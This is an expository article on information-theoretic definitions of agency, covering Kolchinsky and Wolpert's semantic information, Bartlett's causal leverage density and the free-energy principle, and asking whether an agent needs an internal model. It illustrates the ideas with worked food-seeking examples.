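# Information-based theories of agency, active inference and the free-energy principle: does an agent need an internal model?

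## What the theories try to define, and the terms they use

In biology, cognitive science and parts of physics, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to pursue some goal of its own. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is a standard example of an agent, and a rock is a standard example of something that isn't one. The difference is easy to recognise but hard to state in physical terms, because the equations that govern both contain positions, energies and forces but no goals.

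Two families of theory try to define agency mathematically. Researchers in the first use measures of information to work out which correlations with its surroundings a system needs in order to persist (semantic information), or how much of its surroundings a system can control through its actions. The second consists of the free-energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and its associated modelling method, active inference. Its proponents describe a persisting system as if it inferred the causes of its sensations and acted on those inferences. Both families commonly use a measure of persistence, a boundary, sensors, effectors (the parts through which a system acts) and an internal model of the outside world. Theorists disagree about how many of these a definition of agency has to assume, and much of the argument concerns the internal model.

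### Rocks, hurricanes and bacteria

A rock persists because it barely changes, while a hurricane changes constantly and is sustained by energy flowing from warm ocean to cold air. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, point out that a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cold air would be in much the same condition an hour later. A bacterium, by contrast, senses the direction in which a nutrient grows more concentrated and swims that way, and it would starve if its movements no longer matched the location of the food. All three persist, and the hurricane and the bacterium do so far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which energy has stopped flowing and nothing more happens without an outside push. So neither persistence nor distance from equilibrium distinguishes the bacterium. Does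 an account of what does distinguish it have to mention a model of the food somewhere inside the cell?

The literature on which Kolchinsky and Wolpert draw defines an autonomous agent as a far-from-equilibrium system that actively maintains its own existence within some environment. Organisms such as bacteria are the prototype, though a robot could qualify in principle. The word "actively" excludes structures such as Bénard cells, the convection rolls that appear in a layer of liquid over a hot surface whenever the conditions are right. An autonomous agent typically has to acquire information about its environment and respond differently to different conditions. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Physics of Life*, where they say that some non-living systems, perhaps including hurricanes, may hold a stable nonequilibrium state without any semantic information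 about their surroundings. "Actively" is the vaguest word in the definition, and the information measures are largely an attempt to replace it with something one can calculate.

Self-maintenance appeals to these theorists because it seems to be a goal that belongs to the system itself. If an observer can assign goals freely, anything can count as an agent, even a rock with the "goal" of staying where it is. Economists, game theorists and statisticians usually assign the goal themselves. They choose a utility function or some other score and count information as meaningful if it helps raise that score, as tomorrow's share prices would for a trader. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that such information is meaningful to the scientist who chose the score, not to the system. Another tradition, teleosemantics, takes the goal from evolutionary history. A frog snaps at small black spots because, among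 its ancestors, spots correlated with flies and flies were good for frogs. On this view, the spot therefore refers to flies. The goal no longer depends on the observer, but this approach excludes anything without a history of natural selection, such as a protocell or a synthetic organism. It also makes meaning depend on a system's past, whereas these theorists want to find it in what the system does now.

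Self-maintenance may not be as independent of the observer as the motivation suggests. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence with a viability function, a number for the degree to which a system still exists, and they concede that the scientist chooses this function. They defend the choice on the grounds that the function must make sense for any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, that continued existence is a precondition of nearly every other goal, and that one might in principle derive the function from the dynamics. Seven years later, Bartlett and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, made the stronger claim that the viability function emerges from the agent's own dynamics and is not externally imposed. The 2018 paper had presented such a derivation only as a possibility. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, by contrast, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) leave it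 to the observer to decide what the system is trying to do and where it ends and its environment begins.

### The information measures, on one small example

Suppose food is in one of two places, A or B, each with probability 1/2. Y is the location of the food, and X is the agent's internal state. Logarithms are base 2, so every quantity below is in bits.

The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability. It is a technical quantity and has nothing to do with feeling. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, give the example of human body temperature: a reading of 37 °C has low surprise, and a reading of 10 °C has a very high one. Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

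H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The entropy is 1 bit when the food is equally likely to be in either of the two places. If the food were at A nine times out of ten, the entropy would fall to about 0.47 bits, because there would be less left to find out.

Mutual information measures how far the states of two systems depart from independence:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

If food is equally likely to be in either of two places, an agent's perfect record of its location shares 1 bit of mutual information with that location. A record that is right nine times in ten shares 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and one no better than a coin toss shares none. The measure is symmetrical, so the food's location carries as much information about the record as the record carries about the location.

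Transfer entropy brings in time and direction. It is what the present state of one system adds to the prediction of another system's next state, once one knows that other system's present state:

T(Yₜ → Xₜ₊₁) = I(Yₜ ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)

If the agent starts with a blank record and stores the correct location during the first time step, the transfer entropy from food to agent over that step is 1 bit. Over the next step the agent just keeps its record. Mutual information is still 1 bit, but transfer entropy is zero because the agent's current state already predicts its next state. Transfer entropy from agent to food is zero throughout, because the food stays put whatever the agent has stored.

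These all measure syntactic information, which is correlation regardless of how anyone uses it, so the formulas don't depend on whether the agent gets any food. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory to solve a problem in telecommunications, deliberately set aside questions of meaning.

Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The probability of a location y after a sensor reading s is

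p(y|s) = p(s|y) p(y) / p(s)

where p(y) is the prior, the belief before the reading, and p(y|s) the posterior, the belief after it. Say that the agent has a chemical sensor that indicates the right place nine times in ten. One reading of "A" moves the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9. A second, independent reading of "A" moves it to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99; a reading of "B" would instead have taken it back to 0.5.

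The Kullback–Leibler divergence says how different two probability distributions are:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [ p(y) / q(y) ]

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) explains that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Between the belief after one reading (0.9 and 0.1) and the belief before it (0.5 and 0.5), the divergence is 0.53 bits. This equals the mutual information of the nine-in-ten record because mutual information is the divergence between posterior and prior, averaged over the possible readings. Unlike mutual information, the divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them here gives 0.74 bits. The divergence matters to the free-energy principle because variational free energy, an upper bound on surprise, exceeds surprise by exactly such a divergence.

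### The sensorimotor loop

The measures so far require only two systems and a joint probability distribution. Most models of agents add some structure to the exchange between them:

```
                    action A
  agent state X  ───────────────▶  environment state Y
        ▲                                   │
        └───────────────────────────────────┘
                   sensor value S
```

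In the version that Virgo and colleagues use, time runs in steps. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The action and the environment's current state together determine the environment's next state and a sensor value. The sensor value and the agent's current state then determine the agent's next state. For the food-seeker, the action might be a move to the left, the environment's state would include the food and the agent's position, and the sensor value would be the next chemical reading.

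Virgo and colleagues stress that "action" here means only the influence of X on Y, and "sensor value" only the influence of Y on X. Such a loop therefore does not show that anything in it is an agent. To describe a system this way, someone must already have separated the agent from its environment and identified the channels between them, and neither step is trivial for a cell in a broth.

### Three things that people call an internal model

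Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that a fish as a whole is a model of its niche, because its build and physiology reflect the fluid dynamics of the water it lives in. They add that the fish need not construct or store a representation of water to be such a model. Friston, quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues, likewise says that an agent does not have a model of its world but is one. Being a model in this sense means having a structure or dynamics that mirrors those of something else, perhaps coarsely. Theorists differ over how strict the mirroring must be. The cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, meaning that the regulator behaves like a simplified copy of the system under a formal mapping. Bruineberg and colleagues use a much weaker standard, requiring only that the agent has skills that complement its niche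 and that agent and niche together tend towards some equilibrium.

To have a model, a system must have internal states that can be read as beliefs about something outside it, and those beliefs must change as a consistent reasoner's would. Virgo and colleagues, who take the distinction between being and having a model from Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris, make this precise with an interpretation map, a rule by which an observer assigns a belief to each internal state. The map is valid only if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is a legitimate update of the previous belief.

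In the food example, an agent can meet this requirement with a single internal counter that starts at zero, rises by one for each reading of "A" and falls by one for each reading of "B". We can interpret a count of n as the belief that the food is at A with probability 9ⁿ/(9ⁿ + 1). Counts of 0, 1 and 2 then stand for probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and about 0.99, the values that Bayes' rule gave above. This interpretation stays consistent with Bayes' rule for any sequence of inputs, however long, so the agent has a model of where the food is. But the counter does not behave like a small copy of the food, because the count changes while the food stays still.

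An observer who supposes that the sensor is right only eight times in ten can replace the 9 in the formula with a 4, and the beliefs will still update correctly. The counter itself doesn't determine which interpretation is correct. Virgo and colleagues accept that a system generally has many possible interpretations and that the observer chooses among them, although the regularities that make any interpretation possible are real features of the system. They grant that, for this reason, their notion could be classed as "being a model" in Seth and Tsakiris's terms, which illustrates how unsettled the vocabulary is.

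Most people outside these debates probably take "internal model" to mean something more demanding, a simulator that the system runs to decide what to do. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes Craik's model as a surrogate that can run ahead of reality before any overt action, and traces a line from it to AI systems that learn a model and plan with it. The article also reports that even researchers in that field do not agree on what a "world model" is. The counting agent contains no such simulator. It could follow the rule "go to A if the count is above zero" without working out what would happen if it went to B. A second agent might keep the same counter, simulate both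 trips and pick the better one. The two agents would move identically in this little world, so an observer would have to look inside them, or set them a harder task, to tell them apart.

Some theorists include an internal model in the definition of an agent. *The Algorithmic Regulator* defines an algorithmic agent as a system that keeps itself or its kind in existence using an objective function, a planner, and compact models of its world that it learns and runs. The paper then raises the question of how to tell whether a cell or an engineered servo is an agent in this sense. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, from the free-energy literature, attributes an implicit generative model to anything with a Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of states given which the states inside and outside are statistically independent. A generative model is a joint probability distribution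 over observations and their hidden causes. In this account, not everything with a Markov blanket has the special kind of generative model that covers the consequences of action.

Much of the dispute over whether agents need models arises because people have different notions of a model in mind. A bacterium could be a model of its pond without using a model to plan. The real disagreements begin when an argument establishes only the weaker claim, that an organism is a model, and its author or readers conclude that the organism uses one. Bruineberg and colleagues raise a similar objection about *E. coli*. They accept the free-energy principle as an account of how organisms stay within viable bounds, but doubt that the bacterium's activities amount to "inference", because applying the word to so simple a creature stretches it beyond its normal use.

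Kolchinsky and Wolpert tried to define agency without taking a side on whether agents need internal models. Their framework, they wrote, "does not require the system of interest to be decomposed" into sensors and effectors, and it "side-steps questions of what type of 'internal models'" the system employs, if it employs any. The definition therefore leaves open whether bacteria contain such models. It does require a division between system and environment, a timescale, an initial probability distribution and a viability function. Free-energy theorists usually assume more structure than this, with a boundary made up of sensory and active states and an inside that they interpret as a model of the outside. If Kolchinsky and Wolpert's requirements are enough to distinguish a bacterium from a hurricane, then some agents have internal models, but the models are not part of what makes them agents.

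## Semantic information: the correlations a system needs in order to persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert try to tell a bacterium from a hurricane without looking for a model inside either. They ask what would happen if someone shuffled systems among environments. If someone randomly swapped a large number of rocks, each lying in its own field, about as many would crumble to dust within a year as without the swap, so any correlation between the rocks and their fields wasn't helping the rocks last. Some birds hide food around a forest and remember where. If someone moved each of these birds to a random forest, the birds would be as healthy as before and the forests would hold as much food, but the birds' memories would no longer match where the food was, and more birds would die within the year. The shuffle breaks only the correlation between bird and forest, so the extra deaths show how much the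 birds needed it.

In this approach, semantic information is the part of a system's syntactic information about its environment that the system causally needs to keep itself in existence. Quantifying it requires a measure of existence and a way to break the correlations between the system and its environment piece by piece.

### A number for existence

The researcher first divides the world into a system X and an environment Y, each with a finite number of possible states. These can be coarse, such as the concentrations of chemicals in different parts of a cell. The researcher also picks a timescale τ and a joint probability distribution p(x₀, y₀) over the states at time 0. The dynamics, which may be partly random, then determine the distribution at time τ. The division between system and environment must stay fixed during this period, so the 2018 version of the theory doesn't cover an organism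 that grows by absorbing parts of its surroundings.

The viability function is the negative entropy of the system's state at time τ:

V = −S(p_X) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here S is the entropy written as H in the previous section. Viability is a property of a probability distribution, not of an individual system. A rock is always in exactly one state, but it might be in any of a range of states a year from now, and V is high when that spread is narrow.

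Why should a narrow spread count as existing? Suppose that only a small set of states, the viability set, allows the system to go on maintaining itself. For a bacterium the set is tiny. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* cell outnumber the living arrangements by a factor of around 2 to the power of 46 million. If the distribution spreads over much of the space of possible states, most of the probability has to fall outside the viability set, wherever that set happens to be. They derive an approximate limit on the probability of being in a viability set A:

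p(X ∈ A) ≲ (log|X| − S) / (log|X| − log|A|)

If a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which 2¹⁰ are viable, an entropy of 91 bits leaves it at most a 10% chance of being viable. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing which states are viable. Negative entropy is also directly linked to physics by a generalised form of Landauer's principle, under which lowering a system's entropy by n bits releases at least n·k_BT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This makes it possible to compare the energy needed to acquire information with the information's value to the system.

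Low entropy is necessary for staying in a small viability set, but it isn't sufficient, because an organism that reliably collapsed into one particular dead state would have low entropy too. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that the system remains the same thing. Humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so a person who became a rhinoceros by time τ might lose no viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge both points and say that whether the second is a defect depends partly on how self-maintenance is defined.

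They considered other viability functions. The probability of being in the viability set would deal with both problems, but one would have to list the viable states, which is impractical for *E. coli*. Another candidate is distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's distribution and its equilibrium distribution. This has a clear physical meaning because it is proportional to the work one could extract by letting the system relax to equilibrium. But an open system may have no equilibrium distribution. A Bénard cell between a hot plate and a cold one, for example, settles into a steady state in which energy keeps flowing. One could measure the flow itself, but a larger flow doesn't clearly mean better self-maintenance. Negative entropy is the remaining option if one wants a function that applies to every system and can be computed.

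### Scrambling the correlations

The simplest intervention destroys all the correlation between system and environment at time 0. It replaces the joint distribution p(x₀, y₀) with the product p(x₀)p(y₀), which leaves the system's own distribution and the environment's own distribution as they were. The researcher runs the same dynamics from both starting points and compares the results:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

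This difference is the viability value of the information. It is close to zero for the rocks and hurricanes, and large for the birds.

Full scrambling shows that some of the correlation mattered, but not which part. Imagine a system that starts with a correct record of which of two places holds its food, along with 1,000 bits about the environment that have no bearing on its survival. It has 1,001 bits of mutual information with its environment and needs only one of them. To isolate that bit, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use partial interventions. Each consists of a function φ that sorts the environment's states into groups, and the intervention removes the system's ability to distinguish between members of the same group:

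p̂(x₀ | y₀) = p(x₀ | φ(y₀))

When the environment is in state y₀, the intervention draws the system's state at random from its usual distribution given that the environment is in y₀'s group. The remaining mutual information is I(X₀; φ(Y₀)). The intervention changes nothing if each environment state has its own group, and it is the full scrambling if all the states share one group.

Each grouping preserves some amount of information and results in some viability at time τ. They plot the best achievable viability for each amount of preserved information and call the result the information/viability curve. The optimal intervention is the grouping that preserves the least information without changing viability. Any further scrambling of this kind would change viability, so they count all the remaining information as meaningful. The stored semantic information is therefore the mutual information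 under the optimal intervention. Dividing it by the original mutual information gives the semantic efficiency, which lies between 0 and 1. The system with 1,001 bits has an efficiency of about 0.001.

There may be several optimal interventions. If a system has information about two food sources but time to reach only one, an intervention can remove either piece of information as long as it keeps the other. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret this as redundancy. Because an optimal intervention must remove information "without changing viability at all", a correlation that changes viability only slightly counts in full, just like one on which survival depends. The amount of semantic information is therefore the number of bits that make some difference to viability, while the value measures how large that difference is.

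### The food-seeking agent

Kolchinsky and Wolpert demonstrate this with a model of an agent on a row of five locations. One unit of food is equally likely to be at any of them, and the agent starts in the middle, at location 3. The agent's state consists of its position, its satiation (from 5 when full to 0 when dead) and a target, which is its internal record of where the food is. The target is always correct at the start. At each step the agent moves towards the target. If it comes within one location of the food, it eats and its satiation returns to 5; otherwise its satiation drops by one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the dead state an internal entropy of 100 bits, because there are far more ways of being dead than of being alive, and set the probability of leaving that state to about 10⁻³⁴. The timescale is five steps.

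Since the target matches the food exactly, agent and environment begin with log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of mutual information. But food at location 2, 3 or 4 is already within reach, and the agent eats it straight away whatever its target. An intervention can therefore group these three locations, so that an agent with food at location 2 might have a target of 2, 3 or 4. Location 1 can't join the group, because an agent with food there would then have a target of 3 or 4 half the time, and in those cases it would never get close enough to eat. The same goes for location 5.

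That leaves groups with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The target still determines the group exactly, so the remaining mutual information is the entropy of the groups:

(1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) + (1/5) log₂ 5 = 0.464 + 0.442 + 0.464 ≈ 1.37 bits

The agent therefore has 1.37 bits of stored semantic information. The other 0.95 bits distinguish between the three middle locations and make no difference to its survival. Its semantic efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6.

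The optimal intervention also gives each internal state a meaning. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the semantic content of a state x as the probability distribution over the environment's states, given x, after the intervention removes the meaningless correlations. For an agent with target 1, the content is that the food is certainly at location 1, which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. For an agent with target 3, the content is that the food is at 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, which is log₂(5/3), or 0.74 bits. The average over all five targets is again 1.37 bits. The content looks much like a belief, although the calculation doesn't assume that the agent has beliefs.

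The theory doesn't assume a separate memory. The model has a variable called "target", but the formulas combine position, satiation and target into a single state. The same calculation would apply to an agent that had no record but began each run facing the food and kept walking that way. The theory is therefore neutral on whether an agent needs an internal model.

The value of the information in this model is about 22.1 bits, which is roughly the probability that full scrambling starves the agent multiplied by the 100 bits of entropy that death adds. After full scrambling, the target is independent of the food's location. The agent starves if the food is at one end of the row (probability 2/5) and the target is in the middle or towards the other end (probability 3/5), which happens in 6 cases out of 25. If Kolchinsky and Wolpert had assigned 1,000 bits to death, the value would have been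 roughly ten times as large, but the semantic information would still have been 1.37 bits. So the value depends heavily on a number they picked for illustration, while the amount of semantic information mostly reflects the layout of the world and what the agent does in it.

### What a bit costs and what it brings in

Acquiring a bit of information takes at least k_BT ln 2 of work, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, but that bit can bring a system vastly more energy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules of free energy in one of two places, and a system with time to visit only one. Without the bit that specifies the location, the system misses the hamburger half the time and loses 500,000 joules on average, enough in principle to reduce entropy by more than 10²⁶ bits.

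They express this ratio of benefit to minimum cost as the thermodynamic multiplier, which is the value of the information divided by the mutual information:

κ = ΔV / I(X₀; Y₀)

For the food-seeking agent, κ is 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5. A multiplier above 1 means that the benefit of the information exceeds the resources needed to acquire it. Useless information lowers the multiplier because each useless bit takes as many resources to acquire as a useful one and brings no benefit. With only its 1.37 useful bits, the agent would have a multiplier of about 16.

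The cost in this formula is a theoretical minimum, not the energy an organism actually uses. The environment might supply that energy, or the actual amount might be far higher. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest using the actual amount where it can be measured, for instance by counting the ATP molecules a cell consumes. They also ignore any energy stored in the interaction between system and environment, which they acknowledge may not always be justified. If the two are strongly coupled, the scrambling could add or remove a good deal of energy, and the measured effect would then reflect the change in energy as well as the loss of information.

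### Information acquired along the way

The birds in the forest already have their information at time 0, but a bacterium swimming towards sugar has to keep acquiring it. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a second variant, observed semantic information. It starts from transfer entropy, summed over all the steps from 0 to τ, instead of the initial mutual information used for stored semantic information. The intervention changes the dynamics and leaves the starting distribution alone. At each step the system responds to the group φ(yₜ) instead of the environment's exact state yₜ, while the environment responds to the system as before. As with stored semantic information, the researcher looks for the intervention that preserves the least transfer entropy without changing viability. The transfer entropy that remains is the observed semantic information.

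The previous section described an agent that began with a blank record and wrote down the location of the food in its first step. It has no stored semantic information, because at time 0 it has no information at all. If the transfer entropy were fully scrambled, the agent would still write down A or B in its first step, but at random, and it would find the food only half the time. If its viability depends on eating, the 1 bit it normally acquires is observed semantic information.

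Kolchinsky and Wolpert define observation as acquiring information that a system needs in order to persist. Physical systems generally become correlated when they come into contact. A stone in the sun grows warm, and its temperature carries information about the weather, but scrambling that information wouldn't shorten the stone's existence, so the stone has observed nothing in their sense. *Hybrid Life*, a 2022 survey of artificial-life research, summarises the proposal by treating syntactic and semantic information as stand-ins for correlational and causal information respectively. It also attributes to Kolchinsky and Wolpert the conjecture that autonomous agents will generally have high levels of both stored and observed semantic information.

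### Harmful information and degrees of agency

Philosophers who write about meaning usually require that a meaningful state can misrepresent something, as a map can misrepresent a coastline, and a bare correlation doesn't meet this requirement. Kolchinsky and Wolpert claim that their theory does, because the value of information can be negative. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses where the food is and swims away from it. They also ran a version of the five-location model in which the agent moves away from its target until it reaches the end of the row.

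| | Food-seeking agent | Food-avoiding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Semantic information | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Semantic efficiency | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Value of information | 22.1 bits | −13.7 bits |
| Thermodynamic multiplier | 9.5 | −5.9 |

The food-avoiding agent would live longer on average if its record were random, even though the record is perfectly accurate. The fault is in its behaviour, so negative value seems to describe the misuse of correct information better than it describes error. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define a quantity that is closer to error, the semantic information of a single pairing of an internal state with a state of the environment. It is negative whenever the two states occur together less often than they would by chance. If an agent needs to find food at A or B and its record is right nine times in ten,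 the pairing of record A with food at B scores log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −2.3 bits. This negative score fits a map with the coastline in the wrong place much better than the food-avoiding agent's negative value does.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the higher something scores on measures of semantic information, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. On this view, agency is a matter of degree, with no threshold. A rock scores near zero, a food-caching bird scores well above it, and a protocell might fall anywhere in between. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggest that being alive requires a high level of semantic information, though this may not be sufficient.

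They don't settle which measure should be used to judge agency, and the table shows why the choice matters. The food-avoiding agent is as much an agent as the food-seeking one when judged by the amount of semantic information, but it ranks below a rock when judged by the value of information. Neither result is obviously right. An animal that reliably walks away from its food uses its information in a way that looks purposeful, but if survival is the goal that makes it an agent, it is hard to say that it is pursuing that goal.

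### Is the meaning really the system's own?

The scientist chooses the viability function, the boundary, the timescale and the initial distribution, although the theory's appeal was that it would find meaning in the system and not in the scientist's interests. Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend the viability function mainly on the ground, already described, that it applies to any physical system.

Later researchers have not used one universal viability function. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, scrambled a simulated forager's sensor and used its expected lifetime as the viability function. They describe viability as endogenously defined, in contrast to utility, but they also call expected lifetime "an obvious choice" among a number of possible ones. The contrast has some basis, because their forager dies when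 its fuel runs out, and this dead state is part of the model's dynamics whether or not anyone is interested in it. They also report much the same results with other variants of the function. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) uses distance from a stationary or equilibrium distribution, and in another case the negative of the work expended.

*On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) moves furthest from the focus on persistence, counting as semantic whatever information a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence". A drug-delivery system's goal comes from the people who designed it. Once such goals count, a viability function is just a utility function, as in the example of the trader and tomorrow's share prices. Engineers can still use the mathematics, but it doesn't make the meaning intrinsic by itself, because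 that depends on where the viability function comes from.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also reply that one can choose the boundary, timescale and initial distribution that make the semantic information largest. For example, one can hold the boundary and timescale constant, search for the initial distribution under which the system's information has the greatest value, and regard the system as best fitted to that distribution. Searching over boundaries and timescales as well would pick out agents without anyone having to specify them first.

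The five-location model shows that maximising over τ can work. An unfed agent dies at the fifth step, so the information has almost no value when measured at the fourth. There is only one unit of food, so by the model's rules even the successful agents are dead a few steps later, and the value disappears again. Maximising over τ would find the short interval in which knowing the food's location makes the difference between being alive and dead, without any outside judgement about what matters to the agent.

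The initial distribution is less straightforward. If the agent's accurate record and starting position stay the same and only the food's likely location varies, the value of the information is greatest when the food is always at one end of the row or the other, with equal probability, because half of the agents would then starve without their information. The agent has 1 bit of semantic information in that world. But the amount of semantic information is greatest when the left end, the middle and the right end are equally likely, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The world the agent is best fitted for thus depends on which measure is used, and someone has to choose between them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which measure is best for identifying agents.

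Moving the boundary between system and environment can change which kind of information needs to be measured. They mention the artificial pancreas, a device that monitors a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. If the device is part of the environment, the person's survival depends on information that the environment has about the person, which neither the stored nor the observed variant measures. If the device is part of the system, the same information passes between two parts of the system, and measuring it requires another variant. They sketch both extensions without working them out. *Hybrid Life* describes a different way to find the boundary, proposed by David Krakauer and colleagues, which identifies individuals by how well a candidate system's past predicts its own future and requires no viability function.

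The search is also very large. Five environmental states can form groups in 52 ways, and ten states in 115,975. A search over boundaries and timescales would have to repeat the calculation for every candidate, and would require the dynamics of each one. Sowinski and colleagues cite the difficulty of handling large state spaces as one reason why, by 2023, hardly anybody had applied the theory to a realistic organism. Even a completed search would not explain the viability function, because the search requires one from the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one might derive it from the attractors of the dynamics, the states towards which system and environment tend to settle. Bartlett and colleagues give avoiding a "death-like attractor" as an example of viability, which suits a model with one clearly marked dead state. A general method would have to identify which attractors count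 as death when nobody has labelled them.

The theory partly achieves its ambition. Once the choices are made, the dynamics determine which correlations matter and by how much, so nobody has to assign meanings to internal states. Meaning is intrinsic relative to those choices, and researchers are still investigating whether the choices can be intrinsic too.

### Meaning without survival

The arguments so far accept that meaningful information is information that helps its owner survive. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, rejects this. He asks the reader to imagine that the Buddha's early inspirations had been scrambled, so that he grew up to be an ordinary prince. Suppose that he would have lived just as long, and that his family line would have ended when it did. The scrambled information then had no viability value for him, so the theory would class it as meaningless. But the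 world 2,500 years later would be very different without his teachings.

Another of Bartlett's examples is a protein from the last member of an extinct plant species. If the protein turned out to destroy cancer cells, its amino-acid sequence would matter enormously, even though no plant remains for it to keep alive. One could measure its value by the fraction of cancer cells it kills, but Bartlett thinks this is too specific for a general definition. In his view, a small quantity of information in each case changes the future of the larger system around it.

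His alternative keeps the scrambling and drops the viability function. The researcher scrambles some information, lets the whole system run until time τ with and without the scrambling, and compares the two distributions of final states, p and p̂. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far each distribution lies from their average m. Dividing by the number of bits scrambled, Ω, gives the causal leverage density:

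χ = [ ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(p̂‖m) ] / Ω

The agent with a perfect record of which of two places holds the food is certain to eat, and with the record scrambled it eats half the time. If we distinguish only two outcomes, fed and starved, the divergence is 0.31 bits. The intervention scrambled 1 bit, so χ is 0.31. A change counts whether it narrows or widens the range of possible futures. Bartlett notes that destroying information can narrow the range, as when someone burns the only copy of a formula for immortality, or widen it, as when damage to the genes that keep cells coordinated leads to cancer.

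The objection is more convincing than the formula, which measures how easily one could tell the two futures apart, per bit scrambled, rather than how much they differ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p and p̂ don't overlap at all. If scrambling a single bit reliably moves one coin from one box to another and changes nothing else, χ is therefore 1. But if scrambling the Buddha's inspirations erased a million bits, χ could not exceed one millionth, however much history changed. Bartlett also leaves the researcher to choose the timescale and the information to scramble. Like Kolchinsky and Wolpert six years earlier, he suggests that a systematic search might find these, but leaves it to future work.

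A defender of viability could answer the Buddha example by drawing the boundary elsewhere. A monastic order may well depend on the teachings to survive, and if the order is the system, the teachings carry semantic information for it. This answer works, but it makes the result depend even more on the choice of boundary. One could also say that Bartlett has described influence rather than meaning for a system. Scrambling the position of a loose boulder above a village can greatly change the village's future, yet the boulder isn't pursuing anything. Causal leverage density applies to boulders and bacteria alike, which suits his aim of measuring the causal power of information in living, non-living and technological systems. As a definition of agency, however, it leaves out viability, the only part that connected the information to a goal of the system's own.

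## The free-energy principle: from a steady state to beliefs

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how much a system's persistence depends on its information about its surroundings. Karl Friston instead assumes that a system persists and asks what else must then be true of it. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" They answer that the inside of a persisting thing behaves as if it held beliefs about the outside and updated them. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) states the principle more cautiously, writing that persisting systems "can, under suitable assumptions, be described as if" they minimise variational free energy.

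Friston and colleagues compare the free-energy principle to Hamilton's principle of least action in mechanics, which gives a ball's path once someone supplies the details but doesn't explain how to throw it. They say the free-energy principle can't be falsified because it is mathematics. One can only test whether a particular cell or brain meets the definitions, so whether the principle applies depends heavily on the assumptions in those definitions.

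### From random motion to a boundary

Let x be the state of a bacterium and its pond taken together. The derivation starts by assuming that x changes partly by rule and partly at random:

ẋ = f(x) + ω

The flow f(x) is the rate and direction of change without noise, and ω is the noise. Friston and colleagues next assume a steady state, which means that the probability p(x) of finding the whole system in any given state stays the same over the period of interest, even though the bacterium keeps swimming and the sugar keeps drifting. They need this assumption because they define a thing by a statistical independence between its inside and its outside, which is a property of a probability distribution. If the distribution kept changing, the thing might exist only for an instant.

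Given these assumptions, it is a mathematical result that the flow has two parts. One carries the system towards more probable states, and therefore down the slope of surprise. The other circulates among states of equal probability. In symbols,

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇[−ln p(x)]

where Γ is the strength of the noise and Q describes the circulation. (If Q varies from state to state, the formula needs a correction term.) Everything with a steady state therefore tends to reduce its surprise, apart from the effects of noise. This is less of an achievement than it sounds, because a state has low surprise precisely when the system is often in it. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning applies equally to candle flames and concierges until they add a further assumption about noise.

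The derivation then assumes that x divides into four groups of states. In a bacillus, the internal states are those inside the cell, the sensory states are those of the surface membrane, and the active states are those of the protein filaments beneath it. All other states are external. External states cannot directly influence internal or active states, and internal states cannot directly influence external or sensory states. Friston and colleagues call this sparse coupling. The sensory and active states together form the Markov blanket.

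The blanket has to make inside and outside statistically independent:

p(external, internal | blanket) = p(external | blanket) × p(internal | blanket)

Anyone who knows the exact state of the blanket then learns nothing more about the pond by looking inside the cell. This follows from sparse coupling only with extra restrictions on the circulating part of the flow, so it must be either assumed separately or derived from those restrictions. Whether real organisms have such blankets is disputed, as a later section discusses.

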